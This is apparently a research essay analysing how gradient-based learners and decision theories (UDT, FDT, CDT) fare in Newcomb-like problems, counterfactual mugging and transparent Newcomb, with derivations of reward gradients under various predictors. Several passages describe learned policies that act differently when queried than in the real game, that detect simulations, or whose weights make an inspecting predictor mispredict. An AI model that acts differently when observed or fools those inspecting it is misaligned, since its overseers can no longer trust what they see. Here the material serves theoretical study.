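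Steps like this arise naturally when the predictor has interests of its own. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which Alice can lend \$100,000 to a robot that acts for Bob. If the robot cooperates, she and Bob each gain 20 (in thousands of dollars). If it defects, Bob gains 100 and she loses 100. Suppose Alice can examine the robot for free and learns its probability $p$ of cooperating, but not what it will do. She lends if $20p \geq 100(1-p)$, that is, if $p \geq 5/6$. Bob's expected gain is therefore $100 - 80p$ when $p \geq 5/6$ and zero otherwise. A robot that always cooperates earns him 20, and one that cooperates with probability 5/6 earns him 33.3. A gradient learner that starts near $p = 1$ lowers $p$ towards 5/6, overshoots, and stays there because the gradient below 5/6 is zero.

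In the game that Kovařík and colleagues analyse, examining the robot is optional and costs Alice something. Bob can always lower $p$ until lending only just pays, which leaves her no profit to cover that cost, so the only equilibrium is for her to walk away. If Alice can also lend on safer, less profitable terms, Bob has to keep $p$ at about 88% to get her full trust, and both can profit as long as examining the robot is cheap enough.

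### Running the policy

Bell and colleagues point out that it may not be feasible to extract exact action probabilities even with the agent's source code. But anyone who can run the policy can estimate them by sampling. The simplest such predictor runs the policy once, with fresh random numbers, and fills the box if the policy one-boxes on that run. The box is then full with probability $x$, so $J(x) = 5 + 5x$, as before.

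The prediction now comes from a sample of the learner's own policy, so the learner can differentiate that sample's log-probability. Crediting the sample as well as the action adds the missing +10 to REINFORCE's −5, which recovers the total derivative. The learner needs a record of what the sampled run did, but not of how the predictor used the result. If the predictor instead filled the box only when the sampled run two-boxed, the same estimator would return −10 for the prediction.

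*Stackelberg POMDP* (Gerstgrasser, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a general method. A leader commits to a policy and followers adapt to it. For example, a shopping platform decides which sellers to display, and the sellers' pricing algorithms respond. The followers learn about the leader's policy by querying it, which means presenting a situation and seeing what the leader does. The method includes these queries in the leader's training episode. The leader first answers them without reward, then plays the real game against followers that have adapted to its answers. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm can then credit the answers as well as the moves, without differentiating the followers' learning. On the shopping platform, the learned display rules raised consumers' average surplus by 8.4% over the best fixed price cap.

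Gerstgrasser and colleagues also prove that if REINFORCE credits only the second phase, it can on average push the leader toward a lower return. Plain REINFORCE does this in Newcomb's problem, where the sampled run is the first phase and the choice of boxes is the second.

The method of Gerstgrasser and colleagues requires the leader to respond to a given situation in the same way whether a follower is asking what it would do or the game is under way. Without that restriction, a policy could one-box when the predictor asks, two-box in the real game and collect 15. Their experiments show that leaders learn to do this when they can. UDT would do the same if the trial run looked different from the real choice, because it assigns an output to each input and the two runs would be different inputs. So UDT and the learner both one-box here only because the agent can't tell which run it is in.

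### A majority of several runs

A cautious predictor might run the policy three times and fill the box if at least two runs one-box. The chance of a full box is then $3x^2 - 2x^3$, and

$$J(x) = 10(3x^2 - 2x^3) + 5(1-x), \qquad \frac{dJ}{dx} = 60x(1-x) - 5.$$

The derivative is zero at about $x = 0.092$, where $J$ has its minimum of 4.78, and at about $x = 0.908$, where $J$ has its maximum of 10.22. The best policy takes the second box about 9% of the time, because at that rate a majority of the three sampled runs will rarely take it. The learner recovers the total derivative by crediting all three sampled runs as well as its own action. At $x = 0.5$ the three runs together contribute +15, which makes the total +10.

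A learner that starts above 0.092 ends at the best policy. One that starts lower goes to two-boxing and earns 5. From there, one-boxing slightly more often costs something at once but hardly ever produces two one-boxing runs out of three. More runs raise the reward that the agent can reach and also widen this trap:

| Sampled runs | Best probability of one-boxing | Reward there | Starting points from which ascent ends at two-boxing |
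|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | none |
| 3 | 0.908 | 10.22 | below 0.092 |
| 11 | 0.768 | 10.92 | below 0.232 |
| 101 | 0.616 | 11.83 | below 0.384 |

As the number of runs grows, the predictor behaves more like the one that reads $x$ exactly and checks whether it exceeds a half, and the reward at the best policy approaches 12.5. The better-informed predictor is easier to exploit because it gives a mostly one-boxing agent the same full box as a pure one-boxer. The more accurately it measures $x$, the less the agent risks an empty box by keeping $x$ just above a half.

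### Knowing the random numbers

Now give the predictor seed access, meaning that it knows the weights and also the random numbers that the agent will use. It therefore knows the action. One-boxing always earns 10, two-boxing always earns 5, and once again $J(x) = 5 + 5x$. Plain REINFORCE now averages

$$x\cdot\frac{1}{x}\cdot 10 - (1-x)\cdot\frac{1}{1-x}\cdot 5 = +5.$$

REINFORCE needs no correction here, though it did against the other predictors. Both of Parmas's paths now run through a single random draw, and REINFORCE credits that draw with the whole reward, including the part that comes from the full box. CDT still recommends two-boxing, but the fact that the predictor filled the box earlier doesn't affect REINFORCE's estimate, which uses only the association between the draw and the reward.

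Most versions of Newcomb's problem are closer to this case than to one where the predictor predicts probabilities. As Bell and colleagues observe, the predictor usually foresees the action with some fixed accuracy $q$, and an ordinary Markov decision process can represent that. One-boxing then earns $10q$ on average and two-boxing earns $5 + 10(1-q)$, so REINFORCE gives the difference, $20q - 15$, which is positive when $q$ is above 0.75. The total derivative gave the same threshold for a noisy predictor of the policy with the same payoffs.

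Fabian Gloeckle, a machine learning researcher, writes in study notes on his blog that policy-gradient methods already work at the level of policies fixed in advance when the predictor has access to the weights and the sampling seed. He calls this "the UDT setup" and expects that the policies these methods converge to are optimal, though he says this part of the notes is less well researched. He is right about Newcomb's problem, where plain REINFORCE follows the gradient of $J$ and the policy that maximizes $J$ is the one UDT selects. But the result requires the predictor to predict the same draw the agent will make, given the same observation the agent will have. Counterfactual mugging and the transparent version of Newcomb's problem don't meet this condition.

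Even in Newcomb's problem, the choice of estimator matters. Suppose the agent receives a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and one-boxes if $u$ is below $x$. A pathwise estimator would hold $u$ fixed and differentiate the reward with respect to $x$. A tiny change in $x$ doesn't change the action unless $u$ equals $x$, so the estimate is zero on every round, although $J$ has a slope of 5.

Whether a predictor has access to the agent's random seed can depend on a programming detail. Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021), in *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning*, built a library of environments that run copies of the agent. Their Newcomb environment creates a copy, trains it on the same experience as the agent and fills the opaque box according to what the copy does. They report that standard reinforcement learning agents quickly learn to take only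 the opaque box. This seems to contradict Bell and colleagues, whose learners could not settle on one-boxing with proper exploration.

The likely explanation is shared randomness. Alexander and colleagues recommend their environments for agents they call "semi-deterministic", whose identically trained copies always act identically within one run of the program. The copies can do this by, for example, reading from the same stored list of random numbers. Running a copy of such an agent gives the predictor the agent's actual action, which amounts to access to the random seed. If each copy drew its own numbers, the predictor in the same environment would be the one-sample predictor, and plain REINFORCE would learn to two-box.

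A programmer can also lose seed access by accident. *Pseudo-visibility* (Alexander and Pedersen, 2021) describes how to train video game characters to ignore a visible player. During training, the environment calls the policy to find out what the character would have done had the player been invisible, and penalises it for doing anything else. Alexander and Pedersen warn that if the policy uses a pseudo-random generator, each call advances the generator, so the second call may return a different action for that reason alone. A Newcomb predictor that called the agent's policy beforehand would use one random number and leave the agent the next. The predictor would then be taking a single sample without its designer realising, and the average of REINFORCE's estimate would change from +5 to −5. Alexander and Pedersen's remedy is to give each policy its own generator and advance it only during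 training.

### Whether a policy may randomise

In Newcomb's problem, $J$ is the same whether the predictor reads the policy's probabilities, runs the policy once or knows the random seed. In Death in Damascus, $J$ depends on what Death can read. If Death knows only the probabilities, $J(x) = 20x(1-x)$ and mixing evenly earns 5. If Death knows the seed, Death is always waiting in the city the agent chooses. Every policy then earns nothing, so $J$ is flat and REINFORCE correctly returns a zero gradient.

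Kovařík and colleagues make the same point with rock-paper-scissors. Bob's robot plays each move a third of the time. Learning only these probabilities doesn't help Alice, but if she can predict the robot's random numbers, she wins every game. It also matters where the randomness enters. Suppose Bob instead picks at random among three robots, one always playing rock, one paper and one scissors. Alice then wins every time, even if she can read only the probabilities of the robot in front of her, because Bob made his random choice before she examined it. Likewise, an agent that tosses a coin to decide between the policies "always stay" and "always flee" gets no protection if Death reads the policy after the toss.

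Seed access can also leave an agent better off. If Alice can foresee what Bob's robot will do with the loan, she lends only when it will cooperate. Bob's value becomes $20p$, which rises until $p = 1$, and the step at 5/6 disappears. Kovařík and colleagues cite an earlier result that this kind of foresight, even at a small cost to Alice, creates an equilibrium in which both do better than if she could not look.

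Whether UDT recommends mixing depends on what counts as a policy, as it did with the lender that ran two copies. If UDT must assign one definite action to each observation, it earns 0 in Damascus, whichever version of Death it faces, and 10 rather than 10.22 against the predictor that uses the majority of three runs. Outside the philosophical literature, *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also gives an example in which a policy that takes action $a$ a quarter of the time does better than the performatively stable policy, which always takes $b$.

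Gloeckle also proposed the remedy in the loan example, which is to let an output be a probability. He notes that a fixed function can return a probability distribution, as a language model does before anyone samples from it. On this reading, UDT chooses the function, and the sampling happens afterwards.

Another remedy is to count the random number as part of the agent's input, which requires no change to UDT. "One-box if the number is below 0.908" is then an ordinary deterministic mapping that UDT can choose. Its value depends on which numbers the predictor uses in UDT's model of the world. The mapping earns 10.22 if the predictor runs it on different numbers from the agent's, as the three-sample predictor does, but about 9.54 if the predictor uses the same numbers, because the box is then empty whenever the agent takes both boxes.

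This version also shows why Dai revised his original rule, which chose one output at a time. Suppose an agent facing the three-sample predictor is deciding what to do on one random number and expects to two-box on nearly all the others. Switching this number to one-boxing would almost never change a majority vote, and it would lower the payoff by 5 whenever the number came up. So the agent two-boxes on this number too, and by the same reasoning on every other. A gradient learner that starts below 0.092 gets stuck for the same reason. The revised rule avoids the problem because it compares whole mappings, including those that one-box on most numbers.

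### Reading the source code

Each predictor so far has responded only to how the agent behaves. A predictor that reads source code or raw weights can respond to anything it finds there. Its behaviour is then a function $f(\theta)$ of the parameters, so it may treat two agents differently even if they act alike in every situation.

Suppose the agent's parameters include a number $w$ between 0 and 1 that plays no part in choosing actions. The predictor fills the box with probability $x$ as before and also pays the agent $2w$, for no better reason than that it likes large values of $w$. Then

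$$J(x,w) = 5 + 5x + 2w, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial x} = 5, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial w} = 2.$$

A learner that follows the total derivative raises $x$ and $w$ together until both reach 1. The gradient for $w$ comes entirely from the predictor's response. No action's log-probability depends on $w$, so the learner can't recover this gradient by crediting the agent's action or sampled runs of the policy. It has to differentiate the payment or try different values of $w$ and compare the rewards.

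UDT, as a choice among mappings from inputs to outputs, gives no reason to prefer one program to another if they have the same $x$ and different values of $w$, because they implement the same mapping. FDT chooses the output of the agent's decision function, and $w$ doesn't affect that output either. (If the agent could edit its own parameters, "set $w$ to 1" would be one of its actions, and both theories would recommend it.) The learning algorithm is in the position of a programmer deciding which program to write, and $w$ matters to that decision.

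Yudkowsky and Soares would not regard this as a failure of FDT. They call a decision problem fair if its outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in it, and they consider it unfair to punish an agent for its decision procedure. This is a reasonable limit on what FDT has to achieve, because no decision theory can be expected to protect an agent from a predictor that punishes agents for using that theory. But following the total derivative means adjusting whatever raises the reward, whether or not the problem is fair, so it can match FDT only in fair problems.

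One environment in Alexander and colleagues' library rewards the agent for responding quickly, using a debugger to count the steps its program takes. By Yudkowsky and Soares's standard this is unfair, since a fast program and a slow one can return identical actions. Another environment rewards the agent for being deterministic, which it tests by calling the agent's action function again and checking that the answer is the same. Whether that is fair again depends on what a policy is. If a policy consists of action probabilities, then being deterministic is part of how the agent behaves.

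A predictor that reads the weights may also try to judge behaviour and read the wrong ones. Suppose the agent has parameters $u$ and $v$ and one-boxes with probability $\sigma(u+v)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The predictor looks only at $u$ and fills the box with probability $\sigma(u)$. Then

$$J(u,v) = 10\,\sigma(u) + 5\big(1 - \sigma(u+v)\big).$$

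Starting from $u = v = 0$, the total derivative raises $u$ and lowers $v$. Eventually the box is nearly always full, the agent nearly always takes both boxes, and the reward approaches 15. An FDT agent with an accurate model of this predictor would also take both boxes, because the prediction does not depend on its decision. The learner also gives the agent weights that make the predictor wrongly predict one-boxing.

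A predictor can read source code and still respond only to behaviour. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) discusses a program called FairBot, which plays a game against another program whose code it can read. FairBot cooperates once it has proved that the other program will cooperate with it. A Newcomb predictor on the same lines would search for a proof that the agent one-boxes and fill the box if it found one. (Because any real search has a limit, a one-boxer with very convoluted code might still face an empty box, so the problem would be only approximately fair.)

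Such a predictor gives a yes-or-no verdict, which makes gradient learning difficult. For example, suppose an agent always one-boxes if its single parameter $\theta$ is above zero and always two-boxes otherwise. Its value is 10 for positive $\theta$ and 5 for all other $\theta$. The total derivative is zero everywhere except at $\theta = 0$, where it doesn't exist. A learner that starts at $\theta = -1$ stays there, although the best policy is nearby.

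The learner can get round this by randomising the parameter itself. In each round it draws $\theta$ from a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation 1, lets the predictor examine the resulting agent, and credits the draw of $\theta$ with the reward. The average reward is then a smooth function of $m$. Its slope is about 1.2 at $m = -1$, which is enough to learn from, but less than 0.00001 at $m = -5$, where the learner hardly ever draws a one-boxer.

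An agent that chooses randomly between the boxes has a worse problem with the proof-seeking predictor. If the proof must show that the agent one-boxes with certainty, the box is empty whenever the probability $x$ of one-boxing is below 1. For those values, $J(x) = 5(1-x)$, and the total derivative is −5, the same as the partial gradient. The reward jumps to 10 only at exactly $x = 1$. A softmax policy never reaches $x = 1$ because it always gives two-boxing some probability, so even from $x = 0.999$, following the total derivative moves it back toward two-boxing.

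## Counterfactual mugging: paying for a branch that did not happen

Counterfactual mugging separates UDT from EDT because the agent sees the result of a coin toss before it chooses. Vladimir Nesov introduced the problem on LessWrong in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, an honest predictor that is never wrong, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, Omega gives the agent \$10,000, but only if the agent would have paid \$100 if asked after tails. The coin lands tails, and Omega explains the arrangement and asks for the \$100.

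Nesov rules out the easy reasons for paying, so in the world where the agent pays, it loses \$100 and gains nothing. The agent first hears of the game after the toss, so it can't have signed a contract that would fine it for refusing, and it will never meet Omega again. The coin is deterministic, so a believer in many parallel worlds can't argue that the \$100 buys \$10,000 for a counterpart who saw heads.

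Barnett points out that CDT and EDT both refuse to pay. Both condition on what the agent has observed, and given tails, paying only loses the agent \$100. Nor is paying evidence that the agent will get the \$10,000, because it already knows that it won't. UDT chooses a mapping from observations to actions using its prior, in which heads and tails are equally likely, so it pays.

### What a paying policy is worth

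Let $q$ be the probability that the agent pays when Omega asks, and $b$ the probability that Omega hands over the \$10,000 after heads. Then

$$V(q,b) = \tfrac12 \cdot 10{,}000\,b - \tfrac12 \cdot 100\,q = 5{,}000\,b - 50\,q.$$

If Omega runs the policy once to see whether it would pay, or knows the random numbers the agent would use, then $b = q$ and

$$J(q) = 4{,}950\,q, \qquad \frac{dJ}{dq} = \underbrace{-50}_{\text{partial gradient}} + \underbrace{5{,}000}_{\text{response term}} = 4{,}950.$$

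Nesov gives the expected value before the toss as \$4,950 for always paying and \$0 for always refusing.

Omega doesn't have to be infallible. With the adjustable predictor from Newcomb's problem, which has accuracy $\alpha$, $b = q(2\alpha - 1) + (1-\alpha)$ and

$$\frac{dJ}{dq} = 5{,}000(2\alpha - 1) - 50 = 10{,}000\,\alpha - 5{,}050.$$

This is zero at $\alpha = 0.505$, so paying is the better policy once Omega predicts slightly better than chance. The derivative is half of what it would be in Newcomb's problem with \$10,000 in the opaque box and \$100 in the transparent one, because the coin halves both the expected cost and the expected prize. The threshold is therefore the same, and ex ante the two problems differ only in their stakes. What the agent knows when it acts is different in each problem, but $J$ doesn't depend on that.

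The coin doesn't have to be fair either. If it lands heads with probability $h$ and Omega is infallible, the derivative is $10{,}000h - 100(1-h)$, which is positive whenever $h$ is above 1/101, or about 1%.

### Heads episodes contain no action

A learner has more trouble finding the response term here than in Newcomb's problem, because no episode contains both the agent's choice and the reward that depends on it. Take $q = 0.5$ and let Omega run the policy once after heads. Four kinds of episode are then equally likely:

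| Coin | Who chooses | Choice | Reward | Weight from the agent's action | Weight from the simulated choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Omega's copy | pay | 10,000 | none | +2 |
| Heads | Omega's copy | refuse | 0 | none | −2 |
| Tails | the agent | pay | −100 | +2 | none |
| Tails | the agent | refuse | 0 | −2 | none |

The agent takes no action after heads, so those episodes add nothing to plain REINFORCE's estimate, however large their reward. Only the episodes where the agent pays contribute, and the average contribution over all four kinds of episode is −50, so the learner moves towards refusing. Its average reward falls from \$2,475 to \$0, and all of that loss occurs in the heads episodes, which don't affect its updates.

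A value-based learner also learns to refuse. In the state where Omega asks for money, it estimates −100 for paying and 0 for refusing, whatever the value of $q$, so refusing is the only ratifiable policy.

Seed access was enough to make plain REINFORCE one-box, because the action and the full box appeared together in one episode. In counterfactual mugging, Omega may know exactly what the agent would have done after tails, but the agent does nothing after heads, so REINFORCE has no action in that episode to credit for Omega's payment. Gloeckle's expectation that seed access leads policy-gradient methods to UDT's policies therefore fails here.

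Crediting the simulated choice, which is possible with any predictor that samples the policy, adds the missing +5,000 and teaches the learner to pay. It would also work to have the agent's program decide before the toss in every episode whether it would pay, and to record that decision in the training log even when Omega never asks. REINFORCE would then have a sampled decision to credit in every episode, and its estimate would average $\tfrac12 \cdot 10{,}000 - \tfrac12 \cdot 100 = 4{,}950$.

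Trying nearby policies also works, provided the comparison includes the heads episodes. A policy with $q = 0.6$ earns \$2,970 on average and one with $q = 0.4$ earns \$1,980, so the estimated slope is 4,950. A designer who compared the two policies only when Omega asked for money would find that the first loses \$20 more on average each time.

Even when an agent learns to pay, each episode in which it pays \$100 makes it less likely to pay next time. The heads episodes, in which nobody asks it for anything, increase that likelihood by more overall.

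### Whether the agent should pay

Before the toss, everyone would accept the deal. An agent that knew it would refuse to pay after tails would spend up to \$4,950 in advance to have someone make it pay. Commenters on Nesov's post concluded that if you want to be the sort of person who pays when the coin lands tails, you have to pay when it does. Others replied that this argument treats the two results as still equally likely, even though Omega has just said which one occurred.

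Soares and Fallenstein give a general argument for choosing policies. An agent that chooses a whole policy can always pick the one that an agent conditioning on its observations would follow, but the conditioning agent can't always follow the best policy. Averaged over both results of the coin toss, the policy chooser therefore never does worse and sometimes does better. Someone who refuses to pay already knows the result and denies that the average still matters.

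One commenter suggested an everyday parallel. A neighbour spends \$100 on your behalf on a lottery ticket with an even chance of winning \$10,000, the ticket loses, and the neighbour asks for the money back. It seems right to pay. But another commenter replied that people have continuing relationships with their neighbours. The neighbour also didn't base the purchase on a prediction that you would pay.

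An agent can also justify paying without giving up conditioning. If Omega predicts by running a copy of the agent, then an agent that hears the request can't tell whether it is the real agent after tails or the copy after heads. Paying loses \$100 in the first case and wins the real agent \$10,000 in the second. If the agent thinks the two cases equally likely, even a CDT agent that cared about the real agent's money would value paying at \$4,950. Soares and Fallenstein describe policy selection in similar terms: the agent acts as if it couldn't tell whether it was making an observation or only appearing in someone's prediction. Crediting the simulated choice in training has the same effect, since it treats the copy's choice as one of the agent's own.

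This defence works only if Omega runs a copy of the agent. If Omega instead worked out the answer by inspecting the agent's probabilities, an agent that heard the request would know that it was the real one, and CDT would refuse to pay, although $J$ would still be $4{,}950q$.

A symmetric version of the problem makes refusal look worse. Omega asks for \$100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives the agent \$10,000 if it would have paid after the other result. An agent that conditions on the toss refuses either way and gets nothing, while one that always pays ends up \$9,900 richer. But someone who defends refusing can agree that paying is wise here and still refuse in Nesov's version, where nobody who pays the \$100 gets anything in return.

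Barnett thinks the main objection to paying is that only the actual world matters. He quotes Tolkien's Gandalf on deciding what to do with the time one is given, and notes that the philosopher Ralph Wedgwood has built a decision theory on that principle. Barnett's theory, policy-based causal decision theory, evaluates policies by their causal consequences. It could hold the coin fixed at tails or treat it as still random. He chooses the second, so his theory recommends paying, but he admits that he has no compelling argument for paying in this case.

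Barnett argues from another problem, Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver will rescue an agent stranded in the desert only if she can see that it will pay her once it is home. An agent that conditions on being home won't pay, so she leaves it there. Refusing to condition is clearly useful in this case, and Barnett takes this as a reason to accept the same refusal in counterfactual mugging.

The support is only partial, because whoever pays the driver got home by being willing to pay, while whoever pays Omega is \$100 worse off than a refuser who saw the same toss. An agent could follow a mixed rule, conditioning on facts that its policy doesn't influence, such as the coin, but not on facts that its policy helped bring about, such as the rescue. It would pay the driver and refuse Omega. Barnett's argument doesn't exclude this rule. The best reason to reject it is that, before the toss, such an agent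 would still want someone to bind it to pay Omega.

The published version of FDT recommends paying. The request only determines which output to set, so the coin's odds remain even, and paying has an expected value of \$4,950, compared with \$0 for refusing.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept a much larger sacrifice of this kind in a problem called mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer's program will do \$1,000,000 of damage unless the agent sends her \$1,000, and she starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. If she wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of agents who would refuse, then refusing costs \$900 on average and paying costs \$1,000. So an FDT agent refuses even after it has received the demand and knows that refusing will lose it \$1,000,000. Yudkowsky and Soares can at least defend this by pointing out that refusers seldom receive such a demand. Paying in counterfactual mugging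 has no similar defense, because payers see tails just as often as refusers do.

### The training distribution as the prior

The case for paying relies on a probability of one half that the agent no longer holds. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009) traces this number to the time before Omega tossed the coin, when each result had an even chance. But the agent learned of the game and the result at the same moment, so it never knew about the bet while unsure of the coin. The case for paying therefore needs a reason to use the odds at that point rather than earlier or later ones.

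Philosophers have no agreed answer. Christopher Meacham's theory, which is similar to UDT, uses "ur-priors", the beliefs an agent would have before getting any evidence. Barnett reports that philosophers disagree about whether all agents should have the same ur-priors.

For a learner, the training distribution, which the designers choose, plays the role of UDT's prior. If half the training episodes have heads, the heads branch gets half the weight in $J$, even after the agent has seen tails. The infra-Bayesian update also keeps the value of branches that the agent did not observe.

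Another predictor from the comments on Nesov's post shows how much depends on this choice. "No-mega" never asks for anything, and gives \$10,000 to any agent that would have refused Omega. Let a share $p$ of training episodes feature No-mega and the rest Omega. Then

$$J(q) = (1-p)\cdot 4{,}950\,q + p \cdot 10{,}000\,(1-q), \qquad \frac{dJ}{dq} = 4{,}950 - 14{,}950\,p.$$

A learner that follows the total derivative pays Omega if $p$ is below about 0.33 and refuses if $p$ is higher. UDT with the same frequencies as its prior does the same. Both do this even though they can see, when Omega asks for the money, that they aren't dealing with No-mega.

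Commenters objected that someone who has met Omega should consider No-mega very unlikely and pay. That would be a good reason to choose a prior with a small $p$. But the argument doesn't help a learner whose training contained both predictors in equal numbers, because $J$ gives No-mega's episodes their full weight even when the agent is facing Omega.

Training also restores the repetition that Nesov excluded. Over a thousand episodes, a policy of paying earns an average of nearly \$5 million, all of it reward the learner actually receives. Someone who would refuse to pay in the one-off problem can agree that the learner should pay, simply because paying is profitable in the long run.

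### A coin that lands once

Suppose the designers instead toss the coin only once, before training, and use the result in every episode. If it lands tails, Omega asks for \$100 in every episode. What Omega would have done after heads no longer affects any reward, so $J(q) = -100q$. The response term is zero and the total derivative is −100, so even a learner that credits every simulated choice learns to refuse. UDT with a prior from before the toss still values paying at \$4,950, so it pays.

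Barnett imagines a psychologist who keeps tossing a coin until it lands tails and then asks for the money. He says this is a different decision problem, in which an agent following his theory would refuse to pay. A UDT agent that knew how the psychologist worked would refuse too. The learner also refuses, but it would do the same after a single honest toss by Omega, because its rewards are the same however the coin came to land tails.

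Whether the learner loses anything by this depends on what Omega examines after heads. If the single toss had come up heads, $J$ would have been $10{,}000q$, and a learner that credits simulated choices would have learned to pay. An Omega that looked only at the current policy would reward this learner in every episode. The learner would earn \$10,000 an episode after heads and lose nothing after tails. This averages \$5,000 over the toss, slightly more than the \$4,950 from always paying.

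Omega is supposed to reward agents that would have paid after tails, but if the coin had landed tails, training would have produced an agent that refuses to pay. A more thorough Omega would simulate the training as well as the policy, discover this and pay nothing. The learner would then earn nothing whichever way the coin landed. No gradient can correct this, because changing the parameters in the heads run doesn't change what training would have produced in the tails run. The designers would have to choose a different learning algorithm.

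The step size determines how long a fact must last before the learner adapts to it. Suppose the step size, now written $\alpha$, is one millionth. A tails episode then lowers $q$ by 0.0001 on average, and a heads episode raises it by 0.01. The learner would need about 10,000 tails episodes in a row to go from always paying to always refusing. If the designers toss the coin again every hundred episodes, the learner will almost always pay. If they toss it again every million episodes, the learner will refuse for most of each stretch of tails.

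### A digit of π

In a second post, *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), Nesov replaces the coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of π, which is 8. Omega asks for \$100 if the digit is even. If the digit is odd, Omega gives \$10,000 to an agent that would have paid had it been even.

A learner that meets this version in every episode has a total derivative of −100 and learns to refuse, just like one whose single coin landed tails. The designers could have tossed the coin again and got heads, but the 10,000th digit of π will be even in every possible training run.

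There is still an argument for paying. *Should Logical Probabilities Be Updateless Too?* (2012) describes someone who thinks the millionth digit of π is equally likely to be odd or even, and who has to write a program that will later meet Omega. Writing a program that pays amounts to accepting a bet that wins \$10,000 if the digit is odd and loses \$100 if it is even, which is an excellent bet at those odds. But the finished program may be able to prove that the digit is even, and Omega's demand would then seem no different to it from a demand for money because 2 + 2 = 4.

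*Notes on Logical Priors from the MIRI Workshop* (2013) proposes that the agent keep a "logical prior", a set of probabilities for mathematical facts, inherited from creators who could not calculate those facts. The agent would use these probabilities when Omega asks for money, but if someone offered it a straightforward bet on the same digit, it would calculate the digit.

Gradient learning doesn't make this distinction. If training also included a straightforward bet on the 10,000th digit, the learner would soon learn, correctly, to bet on "even". It learns to refuse Omega from the same regularity in its rewards. In the discussion of the 2012 post, one commenter distinguished the question of which AI to write from that of which decision theory to follow, and thought logical priors were very likely the answer to the first. Training does produce an AI, but its rewards already reflect the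 digit, as if the AI's programmer had looked it up beforehand.

The designers can restore agreement with UDT by drawing a new digit for each episode. Nesov observes that choosing the digit's position at random is a perfect analogue of a coin toss. About half the episodes then have an odd digit, and $J$ is again $4{,}950q$.

This assumes that the agent can't recognise Omega's simulations. When the real digit is odd, Omega has to find out what the agent would do if it were even. Suppose Omega runs the policy and falsely announces that the 10,001st digit, which is 5, is even. An agent that can calculate digits will notice that the announcement is false and conclude that it is in a simulation. It can then pay in simulations and refuse in real life, which earns \$5,000 an episode. A learner that can calculate digits would find this policy, and UDT would choose it too, since the true and false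 announcements are different inputs.

Nesov's post contains a way around this. Omega can ask what the agent would do about a different digit, such as the 10,000th, which really is even. If Omega picks the substitute at random from the even digits, the agent can't tell a simulated request from a real one, even by calculating the digit.

Nesov suggests a more drastic method for a single fixed digit, in which Omega edits the agent's program so that its own calculation returns the other answer. One commenter objected that the result would depend on arbitrary details of how Omega edits the program. An agent that knew those details could rewrite its code so that the edited version paid.

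Designers who want a learner to pay Omega when the outcome depends on one fixed digit could also run half the training episodes as if the digit were odd. They would then be supplying the logical prior themselves, through episodes that contradict arithmetic. They would have to use the false digit only in the episodes with Omega to avoid distorting the agent's ordinary bets on the digit.

Not everyone who accepts UDT thinks a UDT agent should pay in the logical version. Another commenter on the 2012 post argued that in UDT, an agent ordinarily learns from an observation where it is within a fixed collection of possible worlds. When it makes a mathematical discovery, it learns something about the collection itself, which changes the value of every policy. The commenter thought this broke UDT's assumptions, and that the answer here seemed to be not to pay.

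The same distinction applies to training. An agent can learn from an observation within an episode which of the training episodes it is in, but following the total derivative means choosing a policy without conditioning on that information. If a fact stays the same throughout training, it affects the whole collection of episodes, and the learner adapts to it as fully as an agent that conditions on it would.

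Other theories have a similar limit. Under Barnett's rule, an agent ignores only what it observes between the first physical version of its policy and its act. If the trained weights count as that first version, the rule does not cover a coin that landed before training. The published formula for FDT also takes the distribution $P$ as given, along with any facts already built into it. A UDT agent that keeps paying because of a digit that was even in every episode must have a prior that did not come from its training.

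## Transparent boxes and XOR blackmail: observations that depend on the prediction

In counterfactual mugging, a coin flip determines what the agent observes, but in transparent Newcomb and XOR blackmail, the agent's own policy partly determines it, because the predictor works out how the agent would respond to an observation before choosing whether to show it. Changing the policy therefore changes both what the agent does after the observation and how often the agent sees it. A learner that credits only the actions taken after the observation misses the change in frequency. In XOR blackmail, this can lead it to a policy that CDT and UDT both reject.

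### A full box in plain sight

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can look into both boxes before it chooses. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023), the predictor fills the large box if it predicts that the agent would one-box after seeing that box full.

The condition "upon seeing the box full" prevents a contradiction. If the predictor had to predict the agent's actual choice, an agent could make any prediction false by following the rule "one-box only if the large box is empty". Under the opposite rule, "one-box only if it is full", either prediction would be true, so the agent's payoff would be undetermined. MacDermott and colleagues attribute the problem to a loop in which the prediction depends on the decision and the decision depends on the prediction. Predicting what the agent would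 do given one particular observation avoids this loop, because that prediction depends only on the policy.

Keep the earlier payoffs, with 10 in the large box when it is full and 5 in the small one. Let $q$ be the probability that the agent one-boxes on seeing a full box. If it sees an empty box, it takes both and gets 5. The predictor runs the policy once on the observation "full", with fresh random numbers, so it fills the box with probability $q$. Then

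$$J(q) = q\big(10q + 15(1-q)\big) + 5(1-q) = -5q^2 + 10q + 5,$$

which rises from 5 at $q=0$ to its maximum of 10 at $q=1$. With $b$ for the probability of a full box, $V(q,b) = b(15-5q) + 5(1-b)$, and the derivative splits into

$$\frac{dJ}{dq} = \underbrace{-5q}_{\text{partial gradient}} + \underbrace{10 - 5q}_{\text{response term}} = 10 - 10q.$$

The partial gradient favours two-boxing at every $q$ above zero. CDT and EDT also recommend two-boxing. EDT usually recommends one-boxing in the ordinary problem, where the agent's choice is evidence about what is in the box, but in the transparent version the agent can already see what is in it.

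Yudkowsky and Soares work through the case with the traditional stakes and a predictor that is right 99% of the time. On seeing a full box, CDT and EDT agents compare \$1,001,000 for two-boxing with \$1,000,000 for one-boxing. An FDT agent compares about \$11,000 for two-boxing with \$990,010 for one-boxing. Although it sees the million, it reasons that if its decision function returned "two-box" on this observation, the box would probably be empty. A UDT agent calculates the same figures from its prior, so the FDT and UDT agents both one-box.

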